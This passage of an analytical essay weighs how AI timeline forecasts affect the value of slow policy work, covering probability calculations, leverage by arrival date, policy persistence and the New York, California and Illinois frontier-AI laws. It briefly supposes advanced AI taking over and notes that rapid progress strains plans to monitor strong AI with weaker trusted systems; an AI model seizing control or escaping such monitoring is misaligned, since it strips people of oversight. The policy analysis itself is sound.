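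People who don't know which forecaster to believe should average the forecasters' chances rather than their dates. Giving each forecaster equal weight puts the seven-year law's chance at 56%, halfway between 30% and 82%. Averaging the medians gives 14 years, and a forecaster with that median would put the chance at 71%. The second method is too optimistic because it replaces a real possibility of very early arrival with a moderate date that neither forecaster believes. In Forethought, Ord suggests something like the first method, writing that people could do a lot worse than mix the distributions of three experts who disagree.

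Most published forecasts rise to a peak some years away and then fall slowly, whereas the constant yearly chance used in these two makes the coming year the most likely one. Kokotajlo's median in March was also about four years off. With that median, the constant-chance formula gives laws due in January 2029, 2033 and 2037 chances of 61%, 31% and 15% of being in time. His actual distribution gives 72%, 37% and 24%, because he thought very early arrival less likely than the formula implies and very late arrival more likely. The formula helps show how lags and medians interact, but anyone evaluating a particular law should read the chance off a full distribution.

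The late part of the distribution matters most to slow policies, and it depends heavily on judgement. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Brendan Halstead started from a model that gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident, partly because the model might have missed some factors, and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. That raised the chance that a rule taking effect in January 2030 would do so before an automated coder arrived from 30% to 40%. For a rule taking effect in January 2035, the chance rose from just over 10% to 20%, which could nearly double the rule's estimated value.

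### The general formula

The simple calculation treats every policy as all or nothing. A more general version adds up a policy's value over every year in which the milestone might arrive:

V = Σ p(t) · w(t) · e(t, L)

- p(t) is the chance that the milestone arrives in year t.
- w(t) is a weight for how much a given effect is worth if the milestone arrives in that year.
- e(t, L) is the share of the policy's full effect achieved by year t, given its lag L.

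If every year has a weight of 1, and the effect is 0 until the lag ends and 1 afterwards, the sum reduces to P(T > L).

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, also says that, in theory, people should weigh the impact of their actions across all timelines by how likely each one is. But as a rule of thumb, he suggests that people in AI safety focus on a single date, at roughly the 30th percentile of their forecast. He chooses a date earlier than the median because he thinks work counts for somewhat more if AI arrives soon, which is a judgement about w(t). Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also separates the probability of a date from the impact of work if that date is right. This separation is useful because two people can agree on p(t) and still disagree about which policy to pursue.

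Kokotajlo's March figures illustrate the calculation for a hypothetical law that reaches its full effect in January 2033 but leads companies to make a quarter of the intended changes by January 2029. The calculation gives every year the same weight and counts only the effect achieved by the start of each period.

| Milestone arrives | Chance | Share of effect achieved | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
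| Before January 2029 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Later | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.46 |

The law keeps 46% of its full value, compared with 37% if it had no effect before 2033. Getting a quarter of the effect four years early adds 9 percentage points because Kokotajlo thought the milestone most likely to arrive in those four years. A legislature may gain more by bringing forward even a weak version of a rule, such as a reporting duty that applies before the audits do, than by strengthening the final version.

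The lag sometimes can't be shortened. Delaney points out that some work consists of steps that have to happen one after another, and gives certain international agreements as a possible example. Hiring more negotiators doesn't help much if each government is waiting for another to move first. For work like this, L is close to fixed, so the work's value depends almost entirely on the forecast.

### Policies that still matter after the milestone

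The simple version's biggest mistake is probably assuming that a late policy is worthless. Even Ord expects late plans only to be badly disrupted. If a late policy keeps some of its value, the date matters less. Suppose the seven-year law is worth half as much if it arrives late. Its expected value rises from 30% to 65% of the full amount for the forecaster with a 4-year median, and from 82% to 91% for the one with a 24-year median. The second forecaster then values it 1.4 times as highly as the first does, down from 2.7.

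How much value a policy keeps if it arrives after the milestone depends partly on whether the milestone is a deadline. Ord treats it as the date by which people need to have had their impact, for instance by working out how to keep AI's aims in line with human ones. tlevin argues that important decisions about AI are spread over the years before and after any milestone. If humanity avoids the worst outcomes, people will still have to decide what to do with the technology.

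The two views can lead to quite different estimates. tlevin uses figures from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who gives a 50% chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by March 2031. Greenblatt puts 40% of the importance of all decisions about AI before 2033, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. A law in force by January 2033 has less than an even chance of taking effect before full automation, but it would be in place for decisions carrying 60% of the importance. With these weights, the policy master's degree comes out ahead by more than before. tlevin then adds a weight for how much difference one person's work makes at different dates, which reverses the answer. The percentages come from a conversation and are little more than informed guesses. Still, Greenblatt expects automation early and places most of the importance after 2032, so short timelines don't by themselves make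 slow policy worthless.

How late a policy can arrive and still be useful depends mostly on its purpose. A safety standard for training the first AI that could take over the world has to be in place before a company trains it. If training takes a year, a standard that takes seven years to establish will be ready in time only if that AI is at least eight years away, which lowers its chance on the 4-year-median forecast from 30% to 25%. Unemployment insurance can come later. Ord told Wiblin that even a superintelligent AI might start out like a brilliant graduate, without the experience and trust that senior jobs require, and that gaining them might take from six months to 20 years depending on the job. If mass unemployment came three years after the capability, a seven-year reform would be ready in time as long as the capability was at least four years away, and its chance on the same forecast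 would rise to 50%.

Even a policy that takes effect in time may not help. The United States brought in its chip export controls within weeks, so their chance of being in time was close to 100% on any forecast. Ord suggests in Forethought that they may well have backfired by 2035, by giving China 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. For a policy like that, e(t, L) is high if the milestone comes soon and could be negative if it comes late.

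### Uncertain lags

When work on a policy begins, nobody knows exactly what L will be. OSHA's workplace-safety rules took anywhere from 15 months to 19 years, so their average was a poor guide to any one of them. The right approach is again to average the chances of being in time across the possible lags. If a law is equally likely to take 3 years or 11, its average lag is 7 years, but on the 4-year-median forecast its chance of being in time is 37%, compared with 30% for a law certain to take 7. The possibility of finishing in 3 years raises the chance more than the possibility of taking 11 lowers it, because a law that takes 7 years is already likely to be too late. On the 24-year-median forecast, the uncertainty makes almost no difference.

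This is some comfort to people working on slow laws, but it assumes they have correctly estimated the average time a law takes. Official timetables tend to leave out delays. Someone who expects a law to take 3 years, when it is equally likely to take 3 or 11, would put its chance of taking effect in time at 59% instead of 37%.

The lag and the milestone date can also affect each other. Legislators may move faster when they can see AI improving quickly. L would then be shorter in the futures where T is short, so multiplying by P(T > L) with a fixed L would undervalue the law. Some policies are meant to delay the milestone, so passing them changes p(t).

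## In which futures does policy work make the most difference?

The examples so far have mostly weighted every year equally. Many people who work on AI policy think effort matters much more in some years than in others, but they disagree about which years.

Leverage is how much good a given effort does if the milestone arrives at a given date. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the milestone comes within three years and a 50% chance that it comes ten to twenty years from now. If someone's work would do four times as much good in the early case as in the late one, aiming at the early case is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and aiming at the late case is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so it is better to aim at the early case even though it is less likely. If the work would do only twice as much good in the early case, aiming at it is worth 0.4, and it is better to aim at the late case.

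Delaney observes that people have paid far more attention to which dates are likely than to where their work would have the most impact. He favors a fairly early date after weighing considerations on both sides.

### The case for early dates

If advanced AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on its risks, so each of them matters more. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) turns this argument into a model. It assumes nobody knows even roughly how hard it is to make AI safe. In that case, each doubling of total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success, so an extra year of work is worth a tenth as much if ten times as much work will be done in total.

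He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, using estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

value of early work ÷ value of late work = 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3

The first number is their estimate that early arrival is about a fifth as likely as late arrival. The second reflects how much better people can predict what will be useful in the near future. The third is the ratio of total resources, because the late problem would receive about ten times as much work. Early work comes out three times as valuable, even though early arrival is less likely.

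The answer depends heavily on whose estimates are used. The five estimates of the resource ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, and at 1.4 late work is about twice as valuable as early work. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, where work done now attracts more work later, late work is about 50% more valuable. However, he put the chance of AI arriving by 2035 at 0.22 times the chance of it arriving in the following 50 years, which now looks much too low. On Ord's forecast, which has a median of 2038, the two chances are probably about equal. Changing the ratio to 1 would favour early work in both models, although the amount of work on each problem has also changed since 2015.

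Policy can also be more precise when advanced AI is near. Officials know which companies are ahead, what methods they use and which politicians they need to persuade. Ord points out in Forethought that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. A plan for AI nine years from now has to allow for changes that large.

Early arrival may also be more dangerous. Some of the main proposals for controlling advanced AI use weaker, trusted systems to monitor stronger ones, and rapid progress makes that harder. Suppose someone thinks advanced AI has a 20% chance of arriving within three years, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% if it does and 2% if it comes later. Early arrival then accounts for 6 of the 7.6 percentage points of total risk, or nearly four-fifths. Delaney makes this argument for people who think the overall risk is low. But early arrival may be safer in one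 respect, because today's systems learn from human writing and may be easier to give human values than whatever replaces them.

Finally, switching from early plans to late ones is easier than the reverse. Someone who prepared for advanced AI in 2028 still has time to make a new plan if 2030 passes without it, but someone who spent those years preparing for 2040 can't get them back if AI arrives in 2028.

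Ord thinks people in AI safety neglect slow projects, but he told Wiblin that work on short timelines is more concrete, more neglected and aimed at the period when society is least prepared. He adds in his Forethought essay that the value of direct work sometimes depends more on how neglected it is than on the chance of finishing too late.

### The case for late dates

People working on AI risk should have more money, staff and influence if transformative AI arrives later. Many of them are early in their careers and will be more senior in ten years. Forethought's research note puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, at 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would increase its resources two- to sixfold. Researchers would also have more time to work out how to use them. Ord warns, though, that people working on AI risk could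 lose influence over a long wait, because years of warnings without the predicted transformation might discredit them.

A very high estimate of the risk from early AI can also be a reason to focus on futures where AI arrives later. If early AI would be catastrophic whatever anyone did, extra policy work could help only in those later futures. Work makes the most difference when success is uncertain, and little when it is nearly impossible or nearly certain. People who agree that early AI is more dangerous can therefore disagree about whether to focus on it.

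Delaney also gives a political reason for favouring late dates: anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen may do better to plan for a later government. Public opinion could also shift. In Forethought, Ord imagines AI causing double-digit unemployment in 2035, which would make politicians consider regulation they would not consider today. In the forum post *AGI Timelines in Governance*, simeon_c (2022) gave a 70% chance that national policy would not have strong positive effects if AGI came before 2030, because a large enough change in public opinion would probably take more than seven years. By strong effects he meant measures such as making companies isolate their most advanced models during training. The American state laws passed so far are much weaker than that.

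Part of the political change came early, when Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts hearings early in 2027 and real momentum for safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. But most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them until January 2029. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, also stresses the veto and reports that analysts expect investment in AI to stay strong in 2027.

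A binding federal safety law probably helps most in futures where advanced AI comes after 2029, though its supporters can draft it and hold hearings before then. State laws have a better chance of helping earlier. According to National Law Review, Congress is now much less likely to override them, so work on state rules has gained value even for someone who expects advanced AI soon.

### Forethought's estimates

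Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, in the Forethought note, tried to put numbers on these arguments. They consider three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research, and set aside how likely each one is:

- By the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies would very probably get there first. Governments would have adopted little AI, no binding international agreement on it would exist, and further progress would come very fast.
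- By the end of 2035, the United States would probably still lead, but China would have a substantial chance. Society would have had a decade to get used to AI at roughly its present level.
- By the end of 2045, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation would probably be slower, with more time to use human-level AI under human control.

Taylor and MacAskill distinguish between preventing AI from taking over and improving the future if it doesn't, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to seize power. Preventing a takeover does more good if people then use their freedom well, and improving society does more good if people are likely to remain in control of it.

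If AI doesn't take over, they estimate, the future is worth 30–50% more with the 2035 date than with the 2027 date. At the top of that range, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would have to reduce it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 case to have more leverage there. The choice also depends on how likely each date is. If the 2027 date is half as likely as the 2035 one, the break-even point rises to 3 percentage points.

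Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well reduce the risk by that much more in the 2027 case. They advise those people to focus on shorter timelines and funders on dates closer to 2035, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry. With more time, funders can build organisations and perhaps pay for large amounts of AI labour. For work on improving a future without takeover, they tentatively recommend planning for dates such as 2045, when they think people are more likely to have kept control. The end of 2027 is about a year away, so their advice about the early date applies mainly to people who already have the right job or contacts.

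Funders who plan for 2035 may still have reason to spend money before then. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled how fast funders should spend and tentatively concluded that they should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and up to 35% in some cases. Funders were spending at most 3% at the time.

Taylor and MacAskill call their work a rough research note and many of its numbers "illegible guesses". They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the early date first. They had expected later dates to look best and changed their minds partly because of their assumptions about China.

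The table gives Taylor's assumptions about which country gains a decisive advantage over its rivals, and the risk that fewer than 20 people then control nearly all the world's resources. The last two rows give each author's estimate of the chance of a near-best future, assuming AI doesn't take over.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that China gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
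| Chance that the United States does | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Risk of extreme concentration of power if China does | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| The same risk if the United States does | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| Value of the future, Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Value of the future, MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

If a Chinese advantage carried the same risk of concentrated power as an American one, and Taylor's other figures stayed the same, the values would be 0.22 for 2027, 0.31 for 2035 and 0.20 for 2045. The value for 2035 would exceed that for 2027 by about 44%, up from about 30%, so Taylor's assumption that the risks differ doesn't explain why 2035 ranks first. The assumption counts mainly against 2045, which would come within about 10% of 2027 without it. (Taylor's published figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, so 2045 was already a little closer to 2027.) This calculation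 probably understates China's importance, because both authors also considered China when estimating whether people with good values would hold power.

The idea that China gains ground over time has some independent support. In 2022 simeon_c put the chance that Chinese companies would catch up by 2035 at 35%, and Ord's warning that export controls may backfire also supports the idea. The bigger guess is that the risk of concentrated power stays near 50% in China for two decades but falls to 7% in America. Taylor expects slower progress and better preparation to protect the United States from a coup. That may be right, but it assumes that American institutions use the extra time well, which is one aim of policy work.

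### When a policy degree pays off

tlevin's example of a two-year policy degree, first published in Multiplier, shows how leverage can change one person's decision. The degree takes up 2027 and 2028, and its 40% boost lasts until the end of 2036. The example starts from decision importance, the share of all consequential choices about AI that falls in each period, using Greenblatt's estimates.

tlevin then multiplies the importance of each period by how much one person's work would matter there. Early work gets a multiplier of 3, because few people are doing it and they can aim it more precisely, and work after 2036 gets 1/3. The last two columns show what happens if both differences are milder.

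| Period | Decision importance | tlevin's multiplier | Weighted share | Milder multiplier | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 1.5 | 24% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 1 | 27% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 1 | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | 2/3 | 28% |

With tlevin's multipliers, the years before 2029 go from the least important period to the most important by far. With the milder multipliers, the four periods are nearly equal in importance, with the years after 2036 slightly ahead. tlevin says the multipliers may be "totally wrong". They come from median answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 internal survey.

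The decision about the degree is less sensitive than the table suggests. Without multipliers, a student who skips it can affect decisions carrying 60% of the importance by the end of 2036, for a score of 60. A student who takes it misses the first 15% but is 1.4 times as effective for the other 45%, for a score of 63, so taking the degree is slightly better. Skipping it is better with tlevin's multipliers, by 87 to 60, and with the milder ones, by 72 to 67. Taking the degree is better only if work before 2029 counts for less than 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years.

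But this assumes that work affects decisions immediately. Suppose it takes two years to have an effect, as a state law might. Work in 2027 and 2028 would then influence decisions from 2029 onwards, after the period with the multiplier of 3. If importance is spread evenly within 2029–2032, skipping the degree is worth 45 by the end of 2036 and taking it is worth 45.5. The case for starting immediately is strongest for people whose work can change something within months, such as a company's safety rules or an agency's test of a new model. It is much weaker for a junior official who would spend two years drafting a bill.

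Delaney thinks people already at leading AI companies or in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all share the same forecast. He expects American government work to matter on almost any timeline, and policy in China and middle powers to matter more on medium and long ones.

### Can work for late dates wait?

Some people argue that the choice is easier than this suggests. They say that policy work to prepare for AI arriving early has to happen now, while work to prepare for a later arrival can wait, if there is still a chance to do it then. They conclude that the early work should come first.

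Some work is better done later. Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* argues that we are nearsighted about time. Someone who works on a distant risk may choose the wrong problem, or solve one that others would have solved anyway with better tools. Ord expected most of the risk from AI to lie decades away, and he thought specialised research might be worth less than a tenth as much if done then rather than later. Detailed rules have the same problem. An official writing a testing standard for the AI of 2040 will do it much better in 2036 than in 2026.

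The same essay explains why other work should start early. Education is more useful at the start of a career because there are more years to use it. An hour spent recruiting people to a cause might produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord also thinks that nearsightedness is less of a problem for general resources, such as money and political influence, because people can apply them to whatever problem turns out to matter. Forethought argues that supporting candidates for state or junior national office makes more sense on a 2035 or 2045 timeline, because they can rise to more powerful positions by then. Money spent in 2034 can't replace the years a politician needs to gain experience in AI policy.

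Ord was less sure about work that has to be done in a fixed order. The business examples he knew of involved delays of at most a couple of years, which anyone planning for 2040 would easily have time for. Diplomacy can take much longer. The Montreal Protocol, for example, came 13 years after the first warning about the ozone layer.

People can usually wait to work out the details of a policy that would be needed only if the milestone comes late, but they can't always wait to start the careers, institutions and negotiations behind it. Even this early work has to be valuable enough to justify the risk of finishing too late. Someone who needs ten years to reach a senior government post would get there around January 2037. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, there is a 24% chance that the milestone would still be ahead, so the post would have to give its holder more than four times as much influence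 as a job available now. On Ord's forecast, the chance is a little better than even, so twice as much influence would be enough.

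## Do early policies last and shape later ones?

A law too weak to prevent a disaster can still be worth passing if it lasts and makes stronger laws easier to pass. For example, once AI companies have to publish their safety plans, a legislature can build on that law by requiring audits of the plans. But an early law can also get in the way of a better one. Political scientists use the term "path dependence" for the way early choices make some later choices easier and others harder.

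### Why early choices can stick

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) uses "path dependence" for processes in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely. He illustrates this with an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The mix of colours settles down, but nobody can predict the final mix, and the early draws influence it most. Adding an extra red ball at the start raises the expected final share of red from 50% to 67%. Adding it when the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour raises the expected share by only half a percentage point.

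Pierson takes four causes of this pattern from the economist Brian Arthur, who studied why some technologies beat others. All four plausibly apply to AI rules:

- Set-up costs. An agency or a compliance department is expensive to create and cheaper to keep running.
- Learning. Officials and companies get better at working with a rule the longer they use it.
- Coordination. A company that sells its model in every state would rather meet one set of requirements than several.
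- Expectations. A legislator who expects California's approach to become the national standard has a reason to copy it, which makes that outcome more likely.

Groups also form around a rule and defend it. They are hard to start but can last a long time. Pierson cites a study of 58 American voluntary associations that had each enrolled a substantial share of the population, usually more than 1%. Of the 40 founded before 1900, ten were still that large a century or more later. The Illinois audit requirement will probably create such a group, because firms that sell AI audits would lose business if the state repealed it.

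Pierson argues that politics is poor at correcting bad choices. Markets often correct them because a better product can drive out a worse one, but laws face no such competition. Voters also struggle to tell which law caused which result, and politicians seldom look far beyond the next election. In most legislatures, changing a law is harder than leaving it alone.

In political science, a critical juncture is a short period when several paths are still open and a small push can decide between them. People who work on AI policy often think they are in one. But they can't use the theory to predict which of today's choices will last, because small accidents can decide the outcome. Pierson accepts that knowing about path dependence may not help policymakers much if they can't recognise it in advance.

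### How long policies last

The best numbers come from a study by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, reported in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). The study covers more than 800 state policies that American voters narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. It uses close votes because popular laws are more likely both to pass and to survive, which would distort a comparison of all passed and failed laws. A policy that won 50.5% of the vote had almost the same support as one that won 49.5%, so a large difference in what happened afterwards is probably due to the vote itself.

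Narrowly passing, rather than narrowly failing, raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Most of the failed policies that eventually succeeded did so in the first few years or decades. Supporters often try again after a narrow defeat. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) found that municipalities where a land-conservation measure barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums on average.

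People who estimate the value of political campaigns have often assumed that a win brings a policy forward by about five years. Freitas-Groff thinks a win adds an average of at least 100 years to the time a policy is in force.

Unlike Pierson, he thinks policies last because people stop paying attention after the vote, which leaves whatever they decided in place. He found no sign that policies build their own support over time or change people's minds. If he is right, a law on a subject that stays in the news should be less secure. In his data, policies that affected more people or had more news coverage before the vote did last less well. AI is in the news constantly, so AI laws will probably be less durable than the average policy he studied.

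Most of his evidence comes from referendums, though he found similar patterns in smaller samples of ordinary legislation. When legislators can bargain over a measure's strength, a failed proposal often passes later in a weaker form. California's SB 1047, which failed, and the weaker SB 53, which passed later, fit this pattern well.

A technology law can also stay in force but stop mattering. The main duties in the Illinois law fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) predicts that the thresholds will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. If developers instead learn to build dangerous models with less computation, the law will not cover some of those developers, but it would still count as surviving in Freitas-Groff's study.

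Someone who expects advanced AI within ten years can ignore the hundred-year figure. Passing a law has a larger effect in the early years, when supporters of a failed law have not yet had time to try again, so the study's results are more encouraging for the next decade than its headline number.

### How AI laws copy each other

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53, and the New York bill was tougher. It required developers to have safeguards against unreasonable risks of critical harm and banned them from deploying models that would create such a risk (DLA Piper, 2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that the New York bill also had higher penalties and covered any developer that spent more than $100 million a year on computing.

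Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its entire text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". DLA Piper reported that the ban on risky deployments would apparently be removed.

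The amended version, which Hochul signed in March 2026, closely tracks the California law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It replaces the threshold based on computing with California's $500 million revenue threshold. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls the change a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect". According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's law still differs by letting regulators write detailed rules and by allowing penalties of up to $3 million for a repeat violation, compared with California's cap of $1 million.

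Illinois copied more deliberately. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) describes the state's bill as "functionally the same" as the other two laws apart from the audits, and reports that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to create a national standard state by state. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the three states have about 20% of the country's population but, by lawmakers' estimate, about 40% of its AI market.

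Illinois requires an audit every year, while New York's version required only one, when a developer became large enough to be covered. The head of a startup coalition complained that changes like this would undermine the common standard. Legislators kept the audits but moved the start date from 2027 to 2028, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

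California's law therefore weakened New York's and gave Illinois a base to build on. It may have had less influence on whether those states regulated AI at all. In June 2025, before SB 53 passed, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues noted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that legislators in Illinois and New York were already considering bills that would require published safety protocols and annual outside audits. Some of the resemblance between the laws comes from ideas that were already circulating.

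Other countries have often copied EU rules. For example, many passed privacy laws that resemble the General Data Protection Regulation. Fewer have copied the AI Act so far. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" AI, a category much like the EU's high-risk uses. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with similar tiers of risk in December 2024. Colorado's 2024 law also regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, but legislators postponed it in 2025. Sorting AI uses by risk is a fairly obvious idea, so these resemblances are only modest evidence of copying.

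### Reversals

President Biden's 2023 order on AI lasted less than 15 months. Freitas-Groff cites research that found low repeal rates for executive orders in general, so this order's early repeal may have been partly bad luck. The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute that the Biden administration had set up, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its priorities.

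Companies can drop their promises just as easily. In its first safety framework, from September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic kept the framework itself, and state laws now require one.

The EU's 16-month postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties was a partial reversal. The duties remain in the Act, so a study that measured only whether the law was still in force would count the law as a success, even though the people the duties protect have to wait longer for that protection.

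A president could undo the American order without anyone else's approval, and a company could do the same with the pledge. The EU needed a new law to postpone the duties it had imposed, and it kept them. No state has repealed a frontier AI law, but California's has applied only since January 2026, too short a time to show much about whether such laws last. Congress could override all three state laws at once.

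### Policy windows and ready-made bills

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why legislatures can ignore a proposal for years and then pass it in weeks. He described three largely independent streams: problems that officials have noticed, proposals that specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when the three come together, and it may close within months as attention moves elsewhere. Advocates who start drafting after a crisis may finish after interest has faded, so Kingdon's theory is a reason to have a bill ready beforehand.

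Existing laws can help later bills pass quickly. In Illinois, both houses had passed an AI bill two weeks after its sponsors announced it on 13 May 2026, partly because legislators had two existing laws to adapt and two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, already supported the bill. But existing text can also help people who want a weaker law, as when Hochul threatened to substitute California's wording.

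The California report argues for acting early in a policy window. Its main example is the internet, whose designers built the first protocols for a small community of people who trusted each other. Researchers were warning about security by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and within a day it had compromised 5–10% of them. Morris was convicted, but the weaknesses remained. Once the internet became a commercial network with many independent operators, nobody could easily rebuild its foundations.

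This is good evidence that early technical decisions can last. It is weaker evidence about laws, because replacing a protocol means changing millions of machines, whereas a legislature can replace a law with a vote. The report also gives conflicting cost estimates. It puts annual damage to the United States at "millions of dollars" but consumer losses at 0.9–4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions.

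Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that safety advocates tried to do too much with the opportunity that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. SB 1047 had failed and left an organised opposition. The AI Act had passed, but had used up a lot of political goodwill. Leicht doubted that two years of advocacy had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely.

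He gives several reasons. Laws against future dangers impose costs immediately and produce few visible benefits. Alliances with unions and other groups made AI safety look partisan or self-interested. Advocates had also lost credibility by warning that AI could help people make pathogens, because later evidence suggested that the risk was still limited. He thinks advocates should have concentrated on building and protecting institutions such as the AI safety institutes, which faced less resistance and could advise governments when the next opportunity to make policy came.

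Events since then have partly supported Leicht. Trump revoked the Biden order, while the American institute survived. But Leicht also expected the opponents of SB 1047 to be more effective next time, yet SB 53 passed nine months after his essay. Illinois's House then passed its bill 110 to 0. The warnings about pathogens also look more credible now. A witness told Illinois senators that three leading companies had found their own models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, Shaw Local reports. Still, all three state laws fall far short of the comprehensive legislation Leicht had in mind, so he may have been right about how much the politics would allow.

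His argument also depends on the forecast that AI will become dangerous gradually, with smaller harms that open new policy windows. He says the argument is weaker if that forecast is wrong. He adds that advocates who believed this window was their only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder.

### Bad rules last too

Freitas-Groff found that many policies stay in place, or remain unenacted, for reasons unrelated to what voters currently want. His results apply to harmful and useless policies as much as to good ones.

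The California report describes a weak rule that blocked stronger ones. By 1964 the US Surgeon General had formally linked smoking to lung cancer. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required only a line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for this line instead of a stronger measure. A proposed South Dakota law would have put a skull and crossbones on packets, but the federal rule overrode such state efforts.

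A federal AI law could do the same. If Congress passed a light disclosure requirement and barred states from going further, Illinois would lose its audits. A weak state law does less damage because other states can still do more, although New York's experience shows it can lower their ambitions.

Making a rule easy to update can limit the harm. The California report recommends ways to adjust thresholds over time and to replace the measures themselves if they stop working. California's law relies on recommendations to the legislature for such changes, while New York's lets a regulator make them directly. New York's approach is quicker, but it lets a hostile administration weaken the rules without a vote.

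### What persistence is worth on different timelines

The two forecasters from earlier each assume a constant yearly chance of reaching the milestone, with medians of 4 and 24 years. The table shows how many years of benefit each should expect from a law that takes effect in one year, does the same amount of good every year until the milestone, and would not otherwise have passed.

| How long the law stays in force | Median of 4 years | Median of 24 years |
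|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 100 years | 4.9 | 32 |

The law is 1.7 times as valuable to the first forecaster if it lasts a century instead of five years, and about seven times as valuable to the second. The first should care more about whether the law will survive the next few years, which is a reason to prefer a statute to an executive order or a company pledge if the statute could also be ready in time.

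The effect on later laws also matters more when the milestone is far away. Suppose the early law is worth 1 on its own, and a much stronger law that would take seven years to pass is worth 10. Passing the early law might raise the chance of the stronger one by 10 percentage points, by creating auditors and experienced officials. It might instead lower that chance by 10 points, by using up political will or making people think the problem is solved.

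| Effect of the early law on the stronger one | Total value, median of 4 years | Total value, median of 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| Raises its chance by 10 points | 0.84 + 0.30 = 1.14 | 0.97 + 0.82 = 1.79 |
| No effect | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Lowers its chance by 10 points | 0.84 − 0.30 = 0.54 | 0.97 − 0.82 = 0.15 |

The first forecaster should support the law in all three cases if doing so takes less than half a unit of effort. For the second forecaster, the law is worth almost twice its direct value if it helps later policy and almost nothing if it hinders it. Someone with long timelines therefore has more to gain from a good first law and more reason to hold out for better wording.

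The 10-point figures are only illustrative, and nobody has measured this effect for AI laws. The American cases so far suggest that a modest first law helps more than it hurts, since Illinois added annual audits within eight months of SB 53's signature. But Illinois legislators could add them only because Congress had not set a weaker national rule.

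## If advanced AI is near, is policy work pointless or urgent?

People who expect advanced AI within a few years disagree about policy work. Some think ordinary laws will come too late, so they would focus on company practice and executive action. Others think having little time makes lawmaking more urgent. Still others would accept burdensome measures that governments would regret if advanced AI turned out to be decades away.

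### Working around the legislature

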